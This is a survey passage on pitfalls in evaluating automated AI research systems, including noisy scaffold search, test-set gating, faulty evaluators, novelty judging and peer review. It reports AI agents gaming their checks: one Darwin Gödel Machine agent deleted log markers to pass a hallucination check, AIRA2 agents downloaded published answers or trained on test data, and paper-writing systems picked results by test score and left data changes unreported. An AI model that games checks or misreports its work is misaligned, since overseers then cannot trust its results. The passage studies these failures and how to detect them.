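All three winning evolved scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, while the majority votes lost only about 5. The majority votes weren't chosen for their 2024 scores, so their loss estimates how much harder the 2025 questions were for this model. Some of that loss could reflect memory of the 2024 questions, since the model's training data runs to June 2024. The scaffolds lost at least 5 points more than the majority votes, and all three did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions.

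The winner's curse can account for a loss of this size. The researchers' estimate of the noise implies that a scaffold's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with three repetitions of every question. If a search scores 50 equally good scaffolds with this much noise, the top scorer will look about 5 points better than it is.

When Gideoni and colleagues reran the winning scaffolds ten times, the scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions fell too. Harder questions can't explain this part of the loss. Independent sampling had seemed to be the best search method with three repetitions, but with ten it was indistinguishable from ShinkaEvolve. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the one from independent sampling 49 per cent of the time.

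### Scoring in stages and comparing whole runs

The researchers' remedy, which they call an *evaluation cascade*, is to score every candidate roughly and then rescore the best ones carefully. In their example, only the top fifth reach the second stage. With 50 scaffolds, running each one ten times takes 500 passes through the questions. Running each one three times and the best ten another ten times takes 150 + 100 = 250. This matches the researchers' estimate that a cascade halves the amount of evaluation. The second stage has to use new runs because some scaffolds reached it through lucky scores in the first. A cascade can still lose a good scaffold that was unlucky in the first stage.

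They combine the cascade with a measure called the *probability of dominance*. This is the chance that a single run of one scaffold beats a single run of every other scaffold in the comparison. For *M* scaffolds with *N* runs each, it is

P(A₁ > A₂, …, A_M) = (1 / N^M) × Σ S

The sum covers every way of picking one run from each scaffold. *S* is 1 if A₁ has the highest score in that combination, 0 if another scaffold does, and a share of 1 if there is a tie. Here is an example with three scaffolds and three runs each:

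| Scaffold | Accuracy in three runs | Mean | Combinations won, out of 27 | Probability of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 22%, 24% | 22% | 12 | 0.44 |
| B | 19%, 21%, 23% | 21% | 6 | 0.22 |
| C | 18%, 18%, 30% | 22% | 9 | 0.33 |

A and C have the same mean, but A wins more often because C's mean depends on one exceptional run. The number of combinations grows quickly, so with many scaffolds a computer would sample combinations at random instead of listing them all. The measure makes better use of noisy runs but doesn't remove the noise. Three runs are too few to show whether C's third run was a fluke.

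With the cascade and this measure, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners on the 2025 questions. Better scoring stopped the search from choosing a poor scaffold, but the one it found did only about as well as the simple method of asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer.

### Arbor: when the test set decides what to keep

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor, the system that builds a tree of hypotheses, with the commercial coding agents Codex (OpenAI) and Claude Code (Anthropic) on six research tasks. They gave each 48 hours per task and reported validation and test scores separately. Arbor had the best test score on all six tasks. Each cell below gives the validation score, then the test score.

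| Task | Better | Starting program | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to train a small language model | Lower | 3,325 / 3,325 | 3,275 / 3,287.5 | 3,225 / 3,237.5 |
| Final error of a language model after a fixed training time | Lower | 1.096 / 1.098 | 1.033 / 1.033 | 1.029 / 1.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks on a computer's command line | Higher | 58.3 / 69.8 | 75.0 / 71.7 | 72.2 / 77.4 |
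| BrowseComp: questions that require web research | Higher | 52.5 / 45.3 | 55.0 / 53.3 | 72.5 / 67.7 |
| Generating questions for search agents | Higher | 4.0 / 5.0 | 12.0 / 12.0 | 16.0 / 18.0 |
| Generating mathematics problems | Higher | 2.0 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 8.3 | 24.0 / 20.8 |

In the last two tasks, the score rewards problems that a strong model often gets wrong at the first attempt but solves within four.

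The two columns of scores come from different questions, so comparing gains is better than comparing levels. On BrowseComp, Arbor gained 20.0 points on validation and 22.3 on the test. Its gains held up about as well on four of the other tasks. The exception is Terminal-Bench, where Claude Code gained 16.7 points on validation but only 1.9 on the test, and Arbor gained 13.9 and 7.5. Jin and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents overfitted the validation tasks. But the sets are small, with 36 validation tasks and 53 test tasks. Arbor's test score is equivalent to solving 41 of the 53 tasks, compared with 37 for the starting program, 38 for Claude Code and 39 for Codex.

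It is also doubtful whether these are test scores in the strict sense, because Arbor uses the test set as a held-out check before it adopts a program. This check rejected many candidates. On BrowseComp, 10 of the 26 hypotheses improved on the starting program's validation score, but Arbor adopted only three. However, using the test set to select programs also biases the final test score upwards.

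The bias grows with the number of candidates that reach the gate and shrinks with the number of test questions. BrowseComp has 300 test questions, so the standard deviation of a score is a little under 3 points. Even if 20 equally good versions had reached the gate with independent errors, luck would have added only about 5 points to the best score, and Arbor gained 22. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so picking the best of just three equally good versions could add 5 points, and Arbor gained 7.5. The real bias is probably smaller because different versions tend to fail on the same tasks, but most of the Terminal-Bench gain could still be luck. The gate also makes the comparison less fair to Codex and Claude Code, which have no such step.

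A third set of questions, used only once after the last cycle, would solve the problem. If there are too few questions for that, the gate could accept only gains above a minimum size, as in Blum and Hardt's Ladder, to exclude tiny and possibly lucky ones. Jin and colleagues also ran the finished program, without further changes, on two other sets of research questions. It beat the starting program on both, which is the best evidence that the BrowseComp gain is real.

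### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

Fresh data doesn't help if the evaluator is faulty, because the same loophole works on the new data. Mathematical problems have this difficulty even though their scores contain no noise. Georgiev and colleagues had to close loopholes that AlphaEvolve found in their numerical checks. A typical weak point is the tolerance for rounding errors. If a problem asks for points at equal distances from one another, and the check accepts distances that agree to ten decimal places, a search can put several points almost on top of each other so that unequal distances pass as equal. A check that samples a function at a thousand places has a similar weakness, because the function can violate the problem's conditions between them.

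In circle packing, even a tiny loophole can matter. If a check allowed circles to overlap by 0.00001, each of the 26 radii could grow by half that amount, which would raise their sum by 0.00013. ShinkaEvolve's packing beat AlphaEvolve's by only 0.00012 in the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, so this tolerance would be enough to produce a false record. The checker they used, which came from AlphaEvolve's own validation script, rejects any overlap that the computer can detect. More generally, people can close such loopholes by using exact arithmetic or by scoring the worst value consistent with the rounding errors.

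The Darwin Gödel Machine had a different weakness, because its agents could edit their own code, including code that the evaluator relied on. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The check searched the agents' logs for special marks. One agent got a perfect score by removing the marks, so the check found nothing, but the original fault remained. The researchers noticed because they could inspect each agent's changes. The general fix is to keep the evaluator, and any records it depends on, where the candidates can't change them.

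AIRA2's evaluator was outside the agents' reach, but some of the answers were on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks taken from recent research. It beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. The researchers then read the code of all the solutions and found problems in five of the 11:

| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
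| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | Downloaded the published answers and looked up each test question |
| SuperGLUE WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Trained on the questions that AIRS-Bench uses as its test |
| APPS (writing programs) | Used a model that had probably seen the problems, or similar ones, in training |
| SICK (two tasks on comparing sentences) | Used models that other people had already trained on almost the same task |

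The FinQA program scored 1.0, while the previous best was 0.78. A perfect score might raise suspicion, but the other cases were less obvious. The researchers don't consider all five cases equally serious. Choosing a well-prepared model, as in the SICK tasks, is often sensible engineering, but it doesn't support a claim to have found a better method.

The researchers count the other six results as clean. Four are on tasks that involve predicting properties of molecules, where models trained from scratch without outside data improved on the best recorded results by 8 to 29 per cent. Another is on Winogrande, a language task that the agent solved with a pretrained model. This seems to contradict the researchers' statement that every winning language task raised at least one concern. But the overall pattern is plausible, since shortcuts are easiest to find where questions, answers and trained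 models are all public.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

A benchmark can reward the wrong candidate even when nobody cheats. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software faults and counts a repair as correct if it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that it no longer usefully measured coding ability. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

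OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might check for a function name that isn't in the bug description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

A loop that optimises its score on such a benchmark discards an improvement that leads to correct repairs if the tests reject them, and keeps a change that helps the model guess what the tests check for or recall a repair it has already seen. This feedback becomes more misleading as scores rise, because the flawed problems are among the hardest to pass. If an agent solves 80 per cent of the benchmark but none of the 82 flawed problems, only 18 of the 100 problems left are sound, and most further gains would come from satisfying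 faulty tests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 per cent is still evidence of improvement. The first and last agents used the same language model, so both could benefit from repairs that the model remembered, and at 50 per cent many valid problems remained unsolved. The evolved agent also did better on Polyglot, a different benchmark. But the audit is a reason not to treat the 30-point gain as an exact measure of improvement, and small differences between agents near the top of the scale are even harder to interpret.

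### Four pitfalls in systems that write papers

In most of the cases above, researchers had the code and could see what had happened. Systems that write whole papers also decide which datasets to use, which measures to report and which experiments to leave out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four pitfalls. Agent Laboratory is an open-source system that takes a project from a literature review to a finished paper.

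The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. They controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, and built one trap for each pitfall.

| Pitfall | The trap |
|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | The system picks four of 20 datasets, whose names and order reveal nothing about their difficulty |
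| Using test data in training | The researchers flip 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so an honest classifier should score at most about 80 or 70 per cent |
| Reporting a flattering measure | Two equally valid measures disagree because the researchers have corrupted the test labels |
| Choosing results by test score | The researchers reverse the test scores of five finished experiments and see whether the system changes its choice |

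**Choosing benchmarks.** In 82 per cent of the runs in which Agent Laboratory chose datasets, it took the first four on the list, with little regard to difficulty. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across the five levels of difficulty when it was given only the datasets' names. When it was also given the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 per cent. Choosing easy datasets makes a paper's scores look high, but it does not obviously make a new method look better than the old ones, because a high previous score leaves little room for improvement.

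**Using test data.** Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test labels in 20 runs each. But a system that did so in a tenth of its runs would still have about a 12 per cent chance of passing this test. In five runs, the AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies above the limit, three of them 100 per cent. It had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, rather than looking at the answers, and it sometimes didn't mention these changes in its papers. Agent Laboratory made similar unreported changes in two runs.

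**Reporting measures.** One measure gives more weight to examples with many different shapes, and the other to examples with many different colours. With *C* as the number of different shapes in an example, the first is

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of *C* over the correct answers) / (sum of *C* over all examples)

When the prompt listed this measure first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the less flattering result. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 runs it reported neither and used other measures. Luo and colleagues conclude that the systems chose arbitrarily, not dishonestly. However, choosing the more flattering measure would have improved the result only slightly, since the two differed by just 3 to 5 percentage points for a simple classifier.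 The systems might choose differently if the gap were 20 points.

**Choosing by test score.** The evidence is strongest for this pitfall. The researchers took five experiments from a project and ranked them in the same order by training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that keeps its test set separate would still choose the same experiment. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

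| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best by validation score | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst by validation score | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Best by validation score | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Worst by validation score | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When validation and test rankings were artificially reversed, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score and the best test score almost half the time. The system is therefore using its "test set" as a validation set, and the test scores in its papers will tend to be too high. Because validation and test scores normally rise and fall together, the reversal shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how inflated a typical result is. A simple fix, which AIRA2 already uses, is to withhold all test scores from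 the part of the system that chooses among experiments.

### What an auditor needs to see

Someone who reads only the finished paper would see few of these problems. Luo and colleagues tested this with an automatic auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified projects by whether they contained a particular pitfall. For each pitfall, they collected 200 projects, half with it and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. The auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every step.

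| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Using test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to between 70 and 80 per cent. Accuracy improved most for detecting test data in the training set, which a single line of code can reveal. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for automated research. Their experiment supports requiring both but doesn't show how much each adds, because the auditor never saw the paper with only one of them.

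The test may also have been easier than real auditing. Some pitfalls were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted them by hand and changed the logs to match. The auditor knew which pitfall to look for and had written rules for recognising it. A shortcut that nobody has thought of, or that leaves no trace in the logs, would be harder to find.

The auditor is not accurate enough to reject papers on its own. With full access, it caught 78 per cent of the projects that had a pitfall, but it also flagged 30 per cent of those that didn't. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 automated papers and 100 of them contain a particular pitfall. The auditor would correctly flag about 78 papers and wrongly flag about 270, so more than three out of four flags would be false alarms. It could still save work, because people would have to check the logs and code of only about 350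 papers instead of 1,000.

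## Studies of novelty and diversity in machine-generated ideas

An auditor with the code and logs can find out how a system reached its result, but not whether somebody else had the idea first. Novelty is hard to measure partly because the word has several meanings. Cropping the background out of the tomato photographs may be new to the system, but it is not new to the literature. Cropping each leaf to a hexagon has probably never been published, but it is not new in substance unless the hexagon does something that other shapes don't. A system can check its own records for whether it has tried an idea before. Checking the literature is harder, and judging substance requires someone to understand what the idea adds.

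### Four measures and their mistakes

The cheapest measure is the distance between *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content usually get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This measure could rate "crop out the background" and "restrict the input to foliar tissue" as far apart, although they describe the same step. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that embedding distances can confuse content with style. When the ideas come from models of different families, the difference between the models typically outweighs the difference between the ideas.

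In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), a language model compares an idea with the most relevant papers from a literature search and decides whether it is novel. This fails if the search misses the right paper, for instance because the proposal calls background removal "foliar isolation". *LigBench* (2026) combines a novelty score based on similarity to published papers, weighted 0.7, with a language model's own estimate, weighted 0.3. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, a renamed old idea might get 0.9 from the search and 0.2 from a model that recognised it, and would still score 0.69 overall.

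Many systems ask a language model how novel an idea is. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated machine-generated research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow, which the judges often missed unless the prompt asked about it. For example, a judge might give a high score to the question of whether cropping helps with tomato leaves photographed in March, which is new but too narrow to matter. A sensible explanation from the judge is weak evidence that its score is right. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested language models on 1,381 research ideas and found that their reasoning closely resembled that of experts, but their novelty scores did not.

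Experts can recognise an old method under a new name only if they already know the method. A specialist in plant disease might rate a technique as new when statisticians have used it for decades.

### The same ideas, a different verdict

Model judges can also contradict themselves. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The researchers labelled a paper novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. They labelled papers less novel if they met the opposite conditions.

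Telling a judge model that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without indicating which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. In another test, where the judges rated one paper at a time, removing the prompt's warning against trivial contributions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.7 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 10 points. Giving the judges five related abstracts improved some models' scores by about 6 points but did not improve others.

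The labels are imperfect because the novel papers were also the best rated, so a judge could do well by recognising quality rather than novelty. But the finding that the judges are unstable doesn't depend on the labels, since a judge that reverses its verdict on the same pair must be wrong one of the two times. A search that filters ideas with such a judge may therefore keep different ideas after a small change to the prompt.

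### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The best-known evidence that machines can produce novel ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which 49 expert researchers in language processing each wrote one idea about how to prompt language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, in which a language model compared expanded proposals in pairs. Another model rewrote all the human and machine proposals in a uniform style.

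Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.84 for human ideas, 5.64 for machine ideas, and 5.81 for machine ideas that one of the researchers had chosen by hand. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it around the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. Stronger human ideas can reverse the result. In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, a computer science professor who did not know the source of each idea compared 30 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 of the novel ICLR papers and preferred the human idea every time.

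The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study, 19 written by humans and 24 by the machine. The researchers had three months to do the experiments and write a short paper, and spent about 100 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the results, again scoring them from 1 to 10.

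| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Change | Machine ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Their final averages were also lower, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that experts overrated the machine ideas on paper, but not that the human ideas were better.

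The fall in novelty is puzzling because the methods stayed the same. Work published in the meantime could have made the methods less novel, but it would have affected the human ideas too. The novelty ratings probably depended on other things, such as how promising the idea sounded. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

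The machine ideas may also have suffered from a form of the winner's curse. The agent picked them from a large pool because a language model rated them highly, so they were likely to look better on paper than they were. Six of them also originally included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the result was the same without those six. People spent an average of 94 hours on each machine idea and 113 on each human idea, though reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. All the projects concerned prompting, and the machine ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may differ in other fields and with newer systems.

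### Searching for the source

Reviewers who rate an idea's novelty may not search for a paper it could have come from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the agent from the 2024 study, four were proposals that the agent's developers had published as examples, and ten were example papers from the first version of the AI Scientist.

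The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to something in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed ideas from two or three papers. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score according to their replies. These authors confirmed a 5 for seven documents and a 4 for five, together 24 per cent of the documents. The share was 36 per cent when it included cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

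One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal published as an example in the 2024 study. Its method matched that of an existing paper on measuring a language model's confidence step by step. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and both record how similar the model's answers are to one another. The study's reviewers had not noticed the match.

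Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two language models to detect the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Only what it remembered from training | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search of the Semantic Scholar database | 51.3% | 68.5% |

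Both models usually recognised the copying once they had the right paper, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the proposals. OpenScholar, a research search tool, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. The test contained only copied proposals, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original one.

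Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that experts who expect plagiarism may see it where there is none, and the source papers' authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points. Those authors may also be too ready to recognise their own work. No expert searched human proposals in the same way, so nobody knows how many would have scored 4 or 5. The study's criteria are also open to criticism, because combining two or three earlier methods is common in human research too and is a problem mainly if the writer doesn't credit them.

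The word "plagiarism" also suggests copying, but a similar method could be an independent rediscovery. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and could only report sources they found, so the true share of borrowed methods could be higher than 24 per cent. Sternlicht and colleagues note that the study measures plagiarism, not novelty. A low similarity score can't show that a proposal contains anything worthwhile.

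### Why searches run out of new ideas

The agent in the 2024 study was given the titles of all its earlier ideas and instructed not to repeat them, but only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Gupta and Pruthi found that even after such filtering, the titles of machine proposals were less varied than those of human papers, with an average spread 0.76 times as large.

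Selection can narrow the range further by filling the population with near-copies of the best candidates. In *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in several fields. In a search for molecules that block JNK3, a protein that drug researchers target, they counted how many molecules passed a selection rule that requires variety. A standard evolutionary search finished with about 50, and their system, EvoDiverse, with about 90. For programs that represent equations, they instead averaged the embedding distance between every pair, so those figures may partly reflect differences in how the model wrote the code.

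EvoDiverse uses *parallel tempering*, a method from statistical physics. It runs a "cold" population that strongly favours good candidates alongside a "hot" one that is more tolerant. If *h*ᵢ is the error of candidate *i*, selection picks it with probability

p(i) = e^(−βhᵢ) / Σₖ e^(−βhₖ)

where β is large for the cold population and small for the hot one. With three tomato classifiers, the chance that selection picks each one first might be:

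| Classifier's error | Hot population, β = 10 | Cold population, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| 0.20 | 34.6% | 25.9% |
| 0.24 | 23.2% | 3.5% |

The two populations also need to exchange candidates, or the hot one's discoveries will never reach the cold one. If the system simply moved candidates across, the cold population would discard most of the weaker arrivals at once, and strong arrivals would take over the hot population. EvoDiverse instead proposes to swap a cold candidate with error *h*₁ for a hot one with error *h*₂, and accepts with probability

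min(1, e^(−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h₂ − h₁)))

where β₁ belongs to the cold population and β₂ to the hot one. If the hot candidate is better, the swap always goes ahead. With the values above and ξ = 1, a hot candidate with an error 0.02 higher moves across 45 per cent of the time, and one with an error 0.06 higher only 9 per cent. The system keeps adjusting ξ so that roughly 30 to 50 per cent of proposed swaps succeed.

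Each method below had the same number of evaluations. The molecule scores are averages for the ten best molecules after a check for variety. GSK3β is another protein.

| Task (higher is better) | One population | Two separate populations | EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules for JNK3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Molecules for GSK3β | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.499 | 2.411 | 2.546 |

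EvoDiverse did better on two of the three tasks. It did no better on the third, GSK3β, but reached good scores sooner. It also found more accurate equations in all four fields that Wang and colleagues tested. In physics, accuracy rose from 0.283 with several separate populations to 0.408 with EvoDiverse, while the measure of variety rose only from 0.287 to 0.305.

These gains may not all come from variety. In the molecule searches, the hot population was prompted for structurally different molecules and the cold one for refinements, so prompting could explain part of the difference. In circle packing, two separate populations were almost as varied as EvoDiverse's but had the lowest score. Variety alone was therefore not enough there, which agrees with the near-zero correlation between variety and success that Zou and colleagues found in FML-bench. All the packings also fall short of the 2.632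 that independent sampling reached in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, although those tests used a different model and budget. Maintaining a second population also means that each one gets only part of the evaluations.

### How reinforcement learning narrowed the range

Training a model on the results of its own ideas can reduce the variety of those ideas much more than selecting parents for new ideas does. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on training a small language model faster and on improving a method for teaching a model mathematics. A language model proposed ideas in words, and software turned them into code and ran the experiments.

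In each batch of the evolutionary search, the model produced some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting program. For the rest, it saw a random selection of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The share of these exploratory ideas started at half and shrank over time. The search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. On the training-speed task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. In a test with GPT-5 on the same task, it also clearly beat independent sampling with the same number of ideas, up to 240.

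Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that scored well. The average score improved on both tasks, but the best score did not. On the training-speed task, 51 of the first 128 ideas either swapped one standard way of normalising the network's signals for another or averaged the network's weights over the course of training. After 68 rounds of training, 119 of 128 did. Ideas that failed to run scored 0, so the model could raise its average by sticking to simple changes like these, which nearly always worked.

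The two methods used different models, so this is not an equal-budget comparison. The evolutionary search also had trouble keeping its ideas diverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a good setting for the mathematics task early and spent every later round on variations of it. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving throughout. A language model classified most of the ideas as "algorithmic" rather than as changes to existing settings, but "algorithmic" meant only that an idea needed new code. The best idea for the training-speed task combined about a dozen adjustments, including a wider network and a slightly higher learning rate. It was effective, but its novelty is doubtful.

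### Should a search reward novelty?

One argument for rewarding novelty is that the route to a good solution may pass through worse ones. If the way out of a maze first leads away from the exit, a search that scores a robot's distance from the exit gets stuck in a dead end, while one that rewards reaching new places may get through. Lehman and Stanley took this argument furthest in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), which proposed searching for novelty alone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a milder example, the best agent descended from two that had scored lower than their parents. A varied set of candidates is also useful when the evaluator is unreliable. If a simulation has misjudged one type of molecule, a chemist can still test the others.

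But a maze has a limited number of places, while a language model can produce endless variations that make no difference. Suppose the tomato team adds up to 10 points for novelty to each classifier's accuracy. A version with 84 per cent accuracy and a novelty of 0.1 gets 85 points, while one with 78 per cent accuracy and a novelty of 0.8 gets 86. If the team measures novelty by the distance between texts, the second version's bonus may come from renaming things, and the search will then favour more changes of that kind.

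Si and colleagues tried a reward of this kind in their reinforcement learning. They penalised ideas by the share of words they had in common with earlier ones:

overlap = (words in both ideas) / (words in either idea)

"Crop the background" and "blur the background" share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. "Crop the background" and "remove the scene behind leaf" share only one of seven, an overlap of about 0.14, although they describe the same change. On the mathematics task, the penalty kept the ideas from becoming more alike, but scores were not much better than without it.

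A safer use of novelty is to let it influence which candidates survive as parents, but not which one wins. MAP-Elites does this by keeping the best candidate of each type, and EvoDiverse does it with the hot population. A useless variation can then waste some evaluations but can't win just by being different. For the tomato classifiers, the team could define types by which photographs each version gets wrong instead of by its code, so that renaming a function wouldn't count as creating a new type. The team would first have to measure how much those mistakes change when the same classifier is retrained with a different seed, or the search will count random differences as variety.

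Comparing candidates with one another can't establish that an idea is new to the literature. Rewarding a high novelty score from a literature search at every step would also favour ideas whose wording hides their sources. The team could instead wait until the tree or evolutionary search is over and ask experts to look for earlier versions of the few best candidates, as Gupta and Pruthi did. The tree or evolutionary search then can't adapt to the experts' verdicts, and the experts have only a few ideas to check.

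## Peer review and automated reviewers as measures of quality

When a system writes whole papers, its developers can submit them to peer review, just as researchers submit their own work. Other researchers read each paper and recommend whether a conference or journal should accept it. They can assess the question, the method and the argument together, which no exact checker or test set can do. But an acceptance means little unless readers know how many papers the developers chose from, how strict the venue was and how often its reviewers disagree.

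### One success in three submissions

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by their tree-search system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, usually with a lower standard than the conference itself. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on the failures and limits of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were machine-generated, but not which ones.

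One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and within the top 45 per cent of submissions. The other two papers fell short. Yamada and colleagues had decided beforehand to withdraw all three, so the workshop never formally accepted the top-scoring paper, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The three papers came from a much larger output:

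| Topic of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks to combine familiar parts in new ways | 25 (shared with the next row) | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong labels and a model's confidence | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

People chose what to keep at every step, but they did not edit the papers. They checked the code, whether an idea suited the workshop, and whether a draft had broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, but among many others and at a higher total cost. This is true, but somebody would still have had to find them. One success in three is therefore a result of the system and its human selectors together, and the success rate of unselected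 drafts is unknown.

Blinding kept reviewers from marking a paper down because they knew a machine had written it, but it could not correct for selection before submission. The warning that some papers were machine-generated may also have made reviewers more suspicious of every paper.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. At least one of the three papers would be accepted 97 per cent of the time if each had a 70 per cent chance, and about half the time if each had only a 20 per cent chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but three papers are too few to show how often it does. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

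### How often human reviewers disagree

The best evidence on the consistency of peer review comes from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In 2021 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The results for 764 papers were:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

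The two committees disagreed on 27 per cent of the papers, and the second rejected more than half of the papers the first had accepted. A single acceptance is therefore a noisy measure of a paper's quality, even at a selective conference.

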